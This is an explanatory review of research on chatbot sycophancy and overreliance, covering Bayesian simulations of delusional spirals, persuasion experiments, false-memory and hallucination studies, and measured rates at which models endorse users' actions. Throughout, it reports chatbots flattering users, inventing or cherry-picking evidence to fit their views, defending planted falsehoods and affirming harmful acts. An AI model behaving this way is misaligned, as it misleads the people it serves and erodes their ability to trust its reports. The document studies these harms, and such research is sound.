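Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) gave Maya's mistake to a simulated user and let her talk to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In their running example she wonders whether vaccines are dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. She starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices a view, picked at random according to her current confidence. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, that is what she says seven times in ten.
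2. The bot receives two new pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most raise her confidence in the view she has just voiced, and makes up a result if neither headline will do.
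4. The user updates her odds by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial. Every reply therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. A "catastrophic delusional spiral" is a conversation in which the user becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim. A user who starts at even odds gets there after twelve more misleading replies than helpful ones, because she needs odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

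The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each rate from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10. With an impartial bot, spirals were very rare, because the chance that bad luck alone ever puts the misleading replies twelve ahead is (2/3)¹², or 0.8 per cent. Spirals were already significantly more common at a rate of 10 per cent, and they kept rising with the rate until half of all users spiralled at 100 per cent. At that point the user receives no real information. The bot's rule favours whatever she said last, whether true or false, so she becomes certain of whichever view she happened to voice early on.

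Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invents evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also produced spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero. Random falsehoods can shift the user's belief, but when she expresses that belief, the bot does not respond with more falsehoods chosen to support it. This comparison is the best evidence in the model that sycophancy does harm beyond that of hallucination.

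Under these settings, if a user is almost sure that vaccines are dangerous and says so every time, the share of replies that support her is π + 0.4 × (1 − π). When π is greater than 1/6, this share is more than half, and the conversation itself keeps her deluded. At lower values of π, the evidence still pulls her back towards the truth on average, so a spiral requires bad luck.

Much therefore depends on the real value of π. Chandra and colleagues suggest a rough figure of 50 to 70 per cent for current models, based on SycEval's tests with factual rebuttals. Anthropic's figure for real conversations about personal guidance was 9 per cent. That is a share of conversations, while π is a share of replies. Neither figure measures π exactly, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

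### True statements and warned users

Two remedies seem obvious: stop the bot from stating falsehoods, or warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated both.

A bot restricted to true statements can still choose between its two headlines. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her whenever at least one headline is alarming, which has a probability of 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent. An impartial bot would bring her alarming news 40 per cent of the time. Selecting headlines supports her belief less often than inventing them would, because on some days both are reassuring and the bot has to report one of them. The sycophancy rate at which the loop takes hold therefore rises from 1/6 for a bot that can lie to 5/12, or about 42 per cent. When every reply is sycophantic, the chance that the user eventually spirals is about 15 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the lying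 bot. In the simulations, even a sycophancy rate of 10 per cent made spirals significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

The warned user knows that the bot may flatter her but not how often. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then revises her estimate of the rate along with her belief about vaccines. If the replies keep agreeing with her, she concludes that they carry little information and discounts them. This cuts spirals to around 1 per cent. They remain significantly above the impartial baseline at sycophancy rates from 10 to 50 per cent, but decline from 60 per cent upwards because constant flattery is easy to spot. The warned user fared worse with a truthful bot than with a lying one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that carefully selected facts give her fewer signs of flattery to notice.

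These last effects are small because of a mathematical limit. If a Bayesian starts at even odds and her assumptions about her source are correct, her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. The warned user's assumptions are correct, so the limit applies to her average risk across all the sycophancy rates she thought possible. Her risk can be slightly higher than that at some rates, but only if it is lower at others. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases still matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

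### How much depends on the assumptions

The unwarned user, who spirals half the time, reasons perfectly from the false premise that the bot is impartial. Nearly all the danger disappears once she drops that premise. News coverage that presented the result as a failure of reason itself, such as The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, is therefore right only in a narrow sense.

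According to The Decoder, Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal user as an upper limit on human robustness, and so expect real people to fare worse. That doesn't follow for the unwarned user, who gives every reply full weight for 100 rounds. A real person may half believe a reply, forget it, get bored, or talk to someone else. Experiments on sycophantic personal advice are a better guide to how people respond.

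The worry is more convincing for the warned user, because knowing about flattery may protect a real person much less than it protects her. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within a few weeks of using a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. He had recognised that the chatbot was flattering him, but he still followed its advice to take more ketamine and cut off contact with his family. The simulated user also wants only the truth about vaccines, while real users may want the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed what people write about ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10 per cent of the discussions expressed positive feelings towards it or related behaviour, and only about 1.3 per cent reported that it had damaged trust.

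The particular numbers matter less. Chandra and colleagues chose them arbitrarily. They report that a user who starts out more certain of the truth spirals less often with every kind of bot, but that the bots' ranking stays the same.

A different kind of model also produces a threshold. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat belief as a quantity that moves continuously. They call it H, the logarithm of the odds, so that zero is complete uncertainty and a positive value leans towards the delusion. In the simplest case:

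rate of change of H = a × H − 2r × sinh(H)

Here *a* is the strength of the chatbot's feedback and *r* is the strength of the user's own scepticism. The function sinh(H) is close to H when H is small and grows much faster when H is large. If *a* is less than 2*r*, scepticism outweighs the feedback and the user drifts back to uncertainty. If *a* is greater than 2*r*, even the slightest lean grows until it settles into a firm conviction. With *r* at 0.5 and *a* at 1.5, for instance, the user ends up about 83 per cent sure of whichever view they leaned towards at the start.

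Strong enough outside evidence can move the user from the false conviction to the true one, but a bot that picks its evidence to suit her only strengthens the feedback. To detect the problem, Ghosh and colleagues suggest opening several separate conversations while uncertain, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others. If the bot gives conflicting evidence to match each lean, it may be sycophantic.

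They define *a* as the bot's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. For a user with no such fondness, *a* is zero, so her safety with any bot is an assumption of the model. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the warned user has no taste for flattery either, but she sometimes spirals. Neither group estimated its settings from real people, so the disagreement is between two sets of assumptions.

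Both models also leave out everyone except the user and the chatbot. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti connect 1,000 simulated people in a network, where each is influenced by their neighbours' opinions as well as the chatbot's feedback. On its own, the network stays stuck in the false belief. A few well-connected "teachers", who move steadily towards the truth and ignore everyone else, eventually bring the rest with them. This result depends heavily on the teachers being immune to persuasion. Still, it suggests why isolation might be dangerous, since someone who has cut off their family, as Torres did, has lost contact with people who might correct them.

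In another extension, by Gallacher and summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, the chatbot's sycophancy changes in response to the user's satisfaction. This two-way feedback speeds up the spiral.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, concentrate on a single step, the choice of examples, and test it on people. Suppose a user has a guess, *h\**, about how something works. An impartial source gives her examples *d* from the world as it is. A sycophantic source gives her the examples she would expect to see if her guess were right, with probabilities P(d | h\*). If she takes these for impartial evidence, each one multiplies the odds of her guess over any rival *h* by P(d | h\*) ÷ P(d | h). The average change in the logarithm of her odds is then:

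sum over examples of P(d | h\*) × log [P(d | h\*) ÷ P(d | h)]

This sum is never negative, and it is positive whenever the two hypotheses predict different things, so on average she grows more confident in her guess. The formula does not depend on the actual state of the world. A user therefore becomes more confident whether her guess is right or wrong, and the examples give her no way to tell which it is.

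The experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule that produced them. In this version the rule was "even numbers". A natural first guess is a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". If an assistant then offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits both the guess and the real rule, so it seems to confirm the guess and can't show that it's wrong. A sequence such as 14, 2, 38 would show this, because it fits only the real rule.

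In the first and third rounds, participants rated how likely their guess was to be right. The table gives the average change in this rating for four of the five groups.

| What the AI provided | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Sequences chosen to confirm the guess | +9.5 |
| Whatever an unmodified GPT model offered | +5.4 |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the guess | −20.6 |
| Random sequences of even numbers | −56.8 |

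Of the participants who saw random sequences, 29.5 per cent discovered the rule, compared with only 5.9 per cent of those who used the unmodified GPT model. Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves much like one instructed to confirm the user's guess, because participants using the two chatbots were statistically equivalent in discovery and confidence. However, the test for discovery was loose. It would have treated any difference smaller than about 12 percentage points as equivalent, and that margin is twice the unmodified model's discovery rate.

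The fivefold gap in discovery is the more impressive result. Confidence rose only slightly with the unmodified model (a *d* of 0.24), but it had limited room to rise, since ratings must have begun fairly high to fall by 57 points in another group. Most of the contrast in the table comes from people who learned that they were wrong. About 70 per cent of those who saw random sequences never found the rule, so many of them gave up a bad guess without finding a better one, though that is still an improvement on being sure of the bad guess.

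Participants also seem to have been more cautious than the theory's ideal user. There are 125,000 ways to pick three even numbers up to 100 in order, with repeats allowed, and only 48 of them go up by two. Someone who treated 8, 10, 12 as a random draw would multiply the odds of "up by two" over "even numbers" by about 2,600 and be almost certain after one example. Participants' beliefs did not shift that sharply, which suggests that people don't treat a chatbot's examples as random draws, or don't fully adjust their beliefs to what the examples imply.

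The puzzle isolates the effect of selection because every sequence the AI offered obeyed the true rule, so participants saw nothing false. But the puzzle is abstract, and participants had little at stake. Batista and Griffiths note that the effect might be weaker for political or social beliefs, because people already hold firmer opinions on them, or stronger, because companies train chatbots hard to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

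### The "dials of belief"

In the models so far, the chatbot misleads the user by choosing what she hears. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a preprint, is about how much weight she gives to what the chatbot says. It proposes that people treat a chatbot's output as testimony, like a report from another person, and that the system's settings, such as memory and the chatbot's stance towards the user, affect how reliable this testimony seems.

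The technical term for that weight is precision, which is high when a source seems to vary little around the truth. In the standard Bayesian formula for combining two estimates:

new estimate = (own precision × own estimate + testimony's precision × testimony) ÷ (own precision + testimony's precision)

Suppose a man gives his business plan a 30 per cent chance of success, and a chatbot puts it at 90. If he gives the chatbot's estimate a quarter of the weight he gives his own, he moves to 42 per cent. If he gives it equal weight, perhaps because the chatbot's replies have been kind for months and mention his late father, the same estimate moves him to 60.

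The preprint compares changing a system's settings to using drugs to change the brain chemistry that governs how much weight a person gives to social evidence. On its account, states involving dopamine may make some people more susceptible. It places delusions at the far end of a range that begins with small, gradual changes in conviction. It also considers good uses of the same settings, such as agents that support people's wellbeing in defined clinical contexts, and bad ones, such as recruitment to extremist groups.

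All of this is a proposal, which could be tested directly by giving people exactly the same advice from a chatbot with and without memory, or after a warm or a cool introduction, and measuring the weight of advice. If the settings work through precision, they should increase that weight for bad advice as well as good. If the difference disappears once the wording is fixed, the settings were only changing what the chatbot wrote. The claim about brain chemistry would be harder to test because it requires comparing people in different clinical or drug-induced states.

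The closest existing evidence comes from *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment that varied the detail and tone of AI responses. People with weaker initial opinions changed their views more, as the formula predicts for someone whose own estimate has low precision. But the experiment did not vary memory or the user's relationship with the chatbot, so it does not distinguish this account from simpler ones.

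### A possible mechanism, of unknown frequency

Chandra and colleagues' simulations show that flattery can produce a delusional spiral even when the chatbot never lies and the simulated user calculates correctly, so it is a mistake to blame such cases entirely on gullible users. Batista and Griffiths found that people miss the truth more often when the examples they see fit their own guesses, at least in a number puzzle.

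It is less clear whether the severe cases work this way, because these models represent a mind as a degree of confidence in one claim. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) accepts that sycophancy reinforces beliefs but argues that there is a deeper change in how the person experiences the world, which it calls "existential drift". The models also leave out changes in how someone lives, such as spending the night talking to a chatbot and no longer seeing friends.

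The simulated rates cannot be used to estimate how often real users spiral. At a sycophancy rate of 50 per cent, the low end of the range that Chandra and colleagues consider realistic, the unwarned user eventually spirals in about three out of ten conversations. If most people behaved like this simulated user, delusions of this kind would be common. The paper by Chandra and colleagues cites nearly 300 documented cases and at least 14 deaths. Many cases surely go unrecorded, but most people must also differ from the simulated user in some way that protects them. They may have shorter conversations, trust the replies less, or hear from other people in between. Researchers would have to measure each of these differences in real users before a model could estimate how often spirals happen, and those who work from chat logs have begun to do so.

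## Experiments in which the assistant is wrong

The unwarned user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation trusts the chatbot as much in the hundredth round as in the first. Real people might learn from a chatbot's mistakes. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving people the same assistant for five conversations in a row and controlling how often it was right.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real ball. People got about half of the answers right, which is no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with "an advisor", and answered each one again. The advisor was the model GPT-4.5, which had hidden instructions to argue for one of the two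 answers as persuasively as it could.

The researchers gave the assistant a track record by having it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched. They ran the experiment with 123 students who saw the correct answer after each conversation, and again with 128 who did not.

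| The assistant's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times out of four | 95% | 90% |
| Right twice | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

When students received feedback, they relied less on the assistant that had always been wrong, though it still persuaded more than half of them. The assistant's record did not affect how much students relied on it when they received no feedback.

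The last question was one that each student had felt unsure about, so they had little to lose by switching. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was one that they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations with feedback, 67 per cent switched to the wrong answer if the assistant had always been right before, and 21 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38 per cent switched if it had always been right and 48 per cent if it had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

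Feedback protected students from the bad assistant but seems to have made them more vulnerable to the good one. The good assistant persuaded 67 per cent of students with feedback to abandon a right answer, compared with 38 per cent of those without it. Students with feedback had better calibrated trust, but this didn't help them spot the one wrong answer. Users of a chatbot that is usually right are in much the same position.

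### Noticing an error without distrusting the source

Students who received no feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with a student, the always-right version persuaded the student 83 per cent of the time and the always-wrong version 53 per cent. But students who had resisted its false claims trusted it as much as everyone else did in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

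The design also made a perfect assistant look the same to students as a useless one. Each student had been wrong about two of the first four questions, and the assistant disagreed with them on two of the four however accurate it was. Someone who knows a lot about cooking can test a chatbot by checking whether it agrees with her about recipes, and earlier experiments with human advisers found that people can sometimes judge an adviser this way without feedback. The result therefore applies best to subjects on which people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. That was the case here, where 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

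People were less likely to abandon a right answer when they were more confident in it. Jones and colleagues pooled all their experiments and estimated that the AI would talk 82 per cent of people out of a right answer they held with 50 per cent confidence, and 60 per cent if they held it with 90 per cent confidence. Students who rated themselves as experts in a subject were no harder to persuade, but those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder.

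People were also bad at working out why the assistant was wrong. On average, students who had seen it fail every time rated the likelihood that it had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. A user who can't tell these apart might think a shopping assistant that steers customers towards certain products is merely error-prone.

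### Human advisers and bare hints

In the third experiment, half of the students had no conversation with the assistant. They saw only a line stating that the correct answer was A or B, under the label "The LLM Assistant says". These hints changed 17 per cent of final answers, compared with 42 per cent for conversations. When students received feedback, the hints, like the conversations, had more effect if the assistant had a good record. They changed 25 per cent of answers when it did and 6 per cent when it did not. This suggests that people learned how well the assistant's answers predicted the truth, and that its arguments added to the effect. Five short conversations gave no clear sign that people formed a special bond of trust with the assistant, although months of use might.

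In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and gave some of them GPT-5 as an adviser and others another participant, with the same instructions to persuade. Everyone received feedback. People ended up on the adviser's assigned answer in 83 per cent of conversations with the AI and 65 per cent of those with a human. The AI was more persuasive even the first time it disagreed with someone (83 per cent against 50), before it had a track record. In the last conversation, having a perfect record rather than a mixed one raised the AI's success rate from 55 to 90 per cent, but made no clear difference for human advisers (45 and 51 per cent).

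These human advisers were not experts. They argued for assigned answers, often against their own first choice, and their typical message was a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they were assigned the right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a doctor or a physics teacher.

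The AI's advantage probably came mostly from what it wrote, so the experiment also does not show that people defer to machines as such. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. About half of those with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and they gave in about as often as those who did not (51 against 47 per cent). Flattery may have contributed, since the AI succeeded more often when its first message flattered the participant, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

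### Saying "I don't know"

Jones and colleagues' participants had to pick one of two answers. Outside the laboratory, people can also decline to answer, which is often sensible. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text so that the model Step 3.5 Flash would make up an answer. Participants could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank.

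In the first four experiments, some participants could press a button to consult the AI. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically. In the last three, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, with AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, with AI |
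|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Among unpaid participants, those without the AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly and those with it answered 9.2 per cent correctly, so the AI must have replaced some right answers as well as giving people answers when they had none. It also made people much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants' average rating was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

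Payment helped a little. People who could choose whether to consult the AI consulted it less often than in experiment 3 (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3), and their accuracy rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. They still did worse than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people more willing to decline, and that the AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign that it did. The effect of payment was small with or without the AI, whose own effect was large even when people were paid.

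The payment rule works like the negative marking that Kalai and colleagues recommend for testing models, so a guess gains money on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with the AI were 73.5 per cent confident on average, so answering was reasonable by their own estimate, but they badly overestimated their chances of being right. On the averages from experiment 2, a participant with the AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and one without it about 8 cents.

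Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But participants had no way to know that. Most had presumably used chatbots that answer film questions well, and the researchers found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got most of these questions right. Following the advice may have been a good habit applied to an unusually bad model. The experiments do show that the habit leaves people with little defence against a bad model, and that a small payment does not restore that defence. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

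### Behaviour that goes with overreliance

A person's final answer can show that they accepted an error, but not how they came to accept it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people while they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot on three tasks. They ranked items by usefulness for survival on the Moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

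The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's instructions and told it to stand by them. It ranked survival items wrongly and changed 11 details of the article, saying, for example, that sneezing flushes out cells rather than particles. It also made 20 false claims about Copenhagen, such as wrong admission prices. For the summary and trip tasks, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that appeared in the participant's own text.

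Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. They then looked for groups that came mostly from people with high or low overreliance, and found five differences:

- People who accepted many errors pasted from the chatbot five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who accepted few pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
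- People who accepted few errors often began by reading the task, without the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in the high-overreliance groups.
- In the ranking task, heavy reliers went back to the chatbot for each item. Others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- Heavy reliers scrolled quickly through the article and pasted a long passage at the end, while others made small changes in particular places.
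- A few people paused for a long time, typed a question, deleted some of it, and then accepted the chatbot's answer anyway.

The last pattern suggests that doubt alone may not be enough. A user who suspects something is wrong and asks the same chatbot about it gets another fluent answer, and here the chatbot had instructions to defend its errors.

The pasting result is partly circular, because anyone who pastes a paragraph with three planted errors into a summary is counted as accepting all three, whether or not they believe them. The instructions also encouraged reliance, because participants had to use the chatbot, had 15 minutes for each task, and knew they might lose some pay if they didn't engage seriously. These patterns could help software decide when to suggest checking an answer, but the study can't show that reading the task first would make a careless user more careful.

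### False memories

Osler's Otto "remembers" a museum that his chatbot invented. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) shows that a chatbot can produce a milder version of this in the laboratory. In the study, 200 people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

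The first group answered on an online form, and the second answered a chatbot that read out the same questions from a script. The third talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer and was instructed to agree with the answers and reinforce them. If someone said there had been a camera by the car, the chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. A fourth group, the control, went straight to the memory test. Everyone took the test that day and again a week later. The table gives the average number of false memories out of five.

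| Before the test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions (control) | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Language-model chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Most of the effect came from the misleading questions. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that such questions can alter what witnesses report, and here asking them in an online form doubled the number of false memories. The two chatbots asked identical questions, so the language model's replies account for the rise in false memories from 1.34 to 1.82. Those replies both confirmed the falsehood and praised the witness, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

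The false memories in the language-model group did not fade over the week, but the control group's nearly doubled, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about a third. Forgetting may explain this, or the first memory test may have introduced some of the details. People who had talked to the language-model chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group.

It is also unclear how much of this effect was a change in memory. A person who has just heard from a "police chatbot" that a camera filmed the robbers' car may report a car because they believe the chatbot, without remembering one. This makes little difference to a court, since the testimony would be wrong either way, but it means the experiment can't confirm Osler's claim that the distortion takes place in the act of remembering.

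### Warnings, and people who already know

In a randomised trial published in 2026, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu had medical students use ChatGPT to help them reach diagnoses. Some saw the standard warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and others saw none. The warning did not significantly change how the students responded to the chatbot's advice, according to Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), who review the trial in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. This result can't rule out a small effect, and medical students may already know the warning well.

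Jones and colleagues told all their participants that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded 89 per cent of them when they felt unsure. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so readers who take it seriously can either doubt everything, which makes the chatbot useless, or carry on as before.

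Bo, Wan and Anderson tested stronger measures against overreliance on 400 people, who worked on logic problems from a law-school admission test and on numerical estimates. The measures were a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that hinted at its answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some cases. But people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad, so they also rejected some good advice.

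More specific information has helped people more. Blanchard and colleagues report that people caught more errors when researchers told them where a particular system tended to fail. People also relied less on wrong answers when contradictions were visible or when sources were cited, probably because sources made checking easier. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. A company that adds such explanations to make its chatbot more transparent could therefore make the chatbot's errors more convincing.

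Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Among those who used language models, 82 per cent knew about hallucinations and 68 per cent said they had encountered one. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49 per cent said it was unchanged, 20 per cent said it had fallen slightly and 31 per cent said it had fallen a lot.

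Unchanged trust is not necessarily a bad sign. One person had been "very skeptical from the beginning", and only six expressed unlimited trust. Some people sensibly said they trusted the model when a mistake wouldn't matter and checked it when one would. But these people were describing their attitudes, and the researchers recruited them mainly through their university, LinkedIn and email. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability after feedback, yet 61 per cent of them still took its final piece of advice. Some survey respondents also seem to have lost trust only when the questionnaire showed them an example of a hallucination. One of them realised that they had been relying on ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, and wondered about giving it up.

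### Advice that is usually right

In most of these experiments, people would have done better to ignore the assistant, because the researchers had made it wrong far more often than a good chatbot is. The results were more favourable in an experiment where the models gave ordinary advice without special instructions. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied quarrels) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered sample questions from the American medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers.

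Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. GPT-5.1's analyses turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.6 per cent of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 2.4 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's analyses never turned a right answer into a wrong one, while those of the worst small model did so in 6.6 per cent of cases. Across the eight models, an average of 2.81 per cent of cases went from right to wrong.

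Participants may have trusted the models too little. The models' answers were right in 65 per cent of cases, so someone who copied them all would have scored more than seven percentage points higher than the average participant. This loss would not show up in a study that measured only overreliance.

Some of the harmful changes followed correct answers from the model. When participants started with the right answer, 10.3 per cent changed to a wrong one after reading an incorrect model answer, and 5.6 per cent did so after reading a correct one. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model's emphasis can mislead even when its facts are correct. In one case the patient had earwax but reported hearing well, and the model's analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. The participant, who had been right, worried about missing something and changed the answer.

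However, no control group reconsidered its answers without reading an analysis. Reconsidering alone would help to explain why 17.4 per cent of wrong answers became right after participants read an incorrect analysis from the model. Some of the benefit and some of the harm may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI.

### Instructed falsehoods and spontaneous errors

In Cheng and colleagues' study, wrong answers from the model led about one in ten initially correct participants to change to a wrong answer. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the conversations led between two and seven in ten to do so. The studies differed in their participants and questions, and also in the source of the errors.

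| Experiments | Source of the falsehoods | What happened if the user objected |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Instructions to argue for an assigned answer | The model usually kept arguing |
| Liu and colleagues | Errors that the researchers planted | The model had instructions to stand by them |
| Chan and colleagues | Misleading questions that the researchers wrote | The language-model chatbot agreed with whatever the witness answered |
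| Marcoccia and colleagues | A model's own hallucinations | The user could not reply |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ordinary analyses, some of them wrong | The user could not reply |

The last column may matter most. The models in Jones and colleagues' first three experiments were instructed to persuade, but they sometimes conceded, mostly when they were defending a false answer and the participant disagreed. When a model conceded, its success rate fell from 71 to 8 per cent. An ordinary chatbot is not instructed to persuade, and the tests of sycophancy described earlier suggest that it often backs down. Challenging a spontaneous error may therefore work better than challenging an instructed one, but a chatbot that backs down easily will also abandon right answers.

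Spontaneous errors can also be smaller. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 made a false statement in about 5 per cent of the conversations in which it defended the right answer, usually one wrong detail in a sound argument. When discussing the billiard ball, for instance, it sometimes said Mount Everest would be about 0.15 millimetres high at that scale, when the correct figure is about 0.04. An error like this is harder to notice than a false conclusion, but does less damage if the conclusion is right.

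Both differences suggest that experiments exaggerate the danger when they instruct the assistant to state falsehoods, but some evidence suggests otherwise. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, watched 16 people use GPT-4 assistants for help with PowerPoint and Excel. Nobody had told the assistants to make mistakes, yet participants often followed wrong instructions word for word without realising they were wrong. Many failed to finish their tasks. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants also saw real hallucinations and hardly ever declined to answer.

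A spontaneous error might even be more convincing than an instructed one. When Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record could not distort the comparison, the AI persuaded 81 per cent of people when it argued for the truth and 71 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. They point out that the true answer was also the one the model would have given without instructions. The truth may therefore have been more persuasive because the model was arguing for its default answer, as it also does when it hallucinates spontaneously. Researchers could test this by collecting real hallucinations, instructing another model to defend the same false claims, and comparing how many people accept each version.

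## Experiments in which the assistant agrees too much

Every question in Jones and colleagues' study had a right answer, so they could count how often their assistant misled people. Most requests for personal advice have no right answer, so a chatbot can flatter someone without stating anything false, for example by taking her side when she asks whether she was right to skip her sister's wedding. Two teams tested this kind of flattery against different control chatbots, and their results seem to conflict.

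### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *Science* in March 2026, begins by comparing 11 models with people. Cheng and colleagues collected descriptions of things people had done or were thinking of doing, had the models reply, and worked out how often each model approved:

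action endorsement rate = replies that affirm the action ÷ (replies that affirm it + replies that do not)

Replies that took no clear position don't count.

The largest comparison with people used 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The human advisers endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so "48% more" on average. The chart shows each model's difference from the human rate, so this probably means 48 percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87 per cent, rather than the 58 per cent that a relative increase would give. The figure covers a minority of replies, because the typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the requests. Cheng and colleagues report that the pattern holds when they count the vaguer replies in other ways.

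The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them in 51 per cent of cases. In one example, reprinted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described it as unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

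Finally, the models endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, including forging a supervisor's signature. The widely quoted figure that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than humans do appears to be the average of these three results, although the last has no human comparison.

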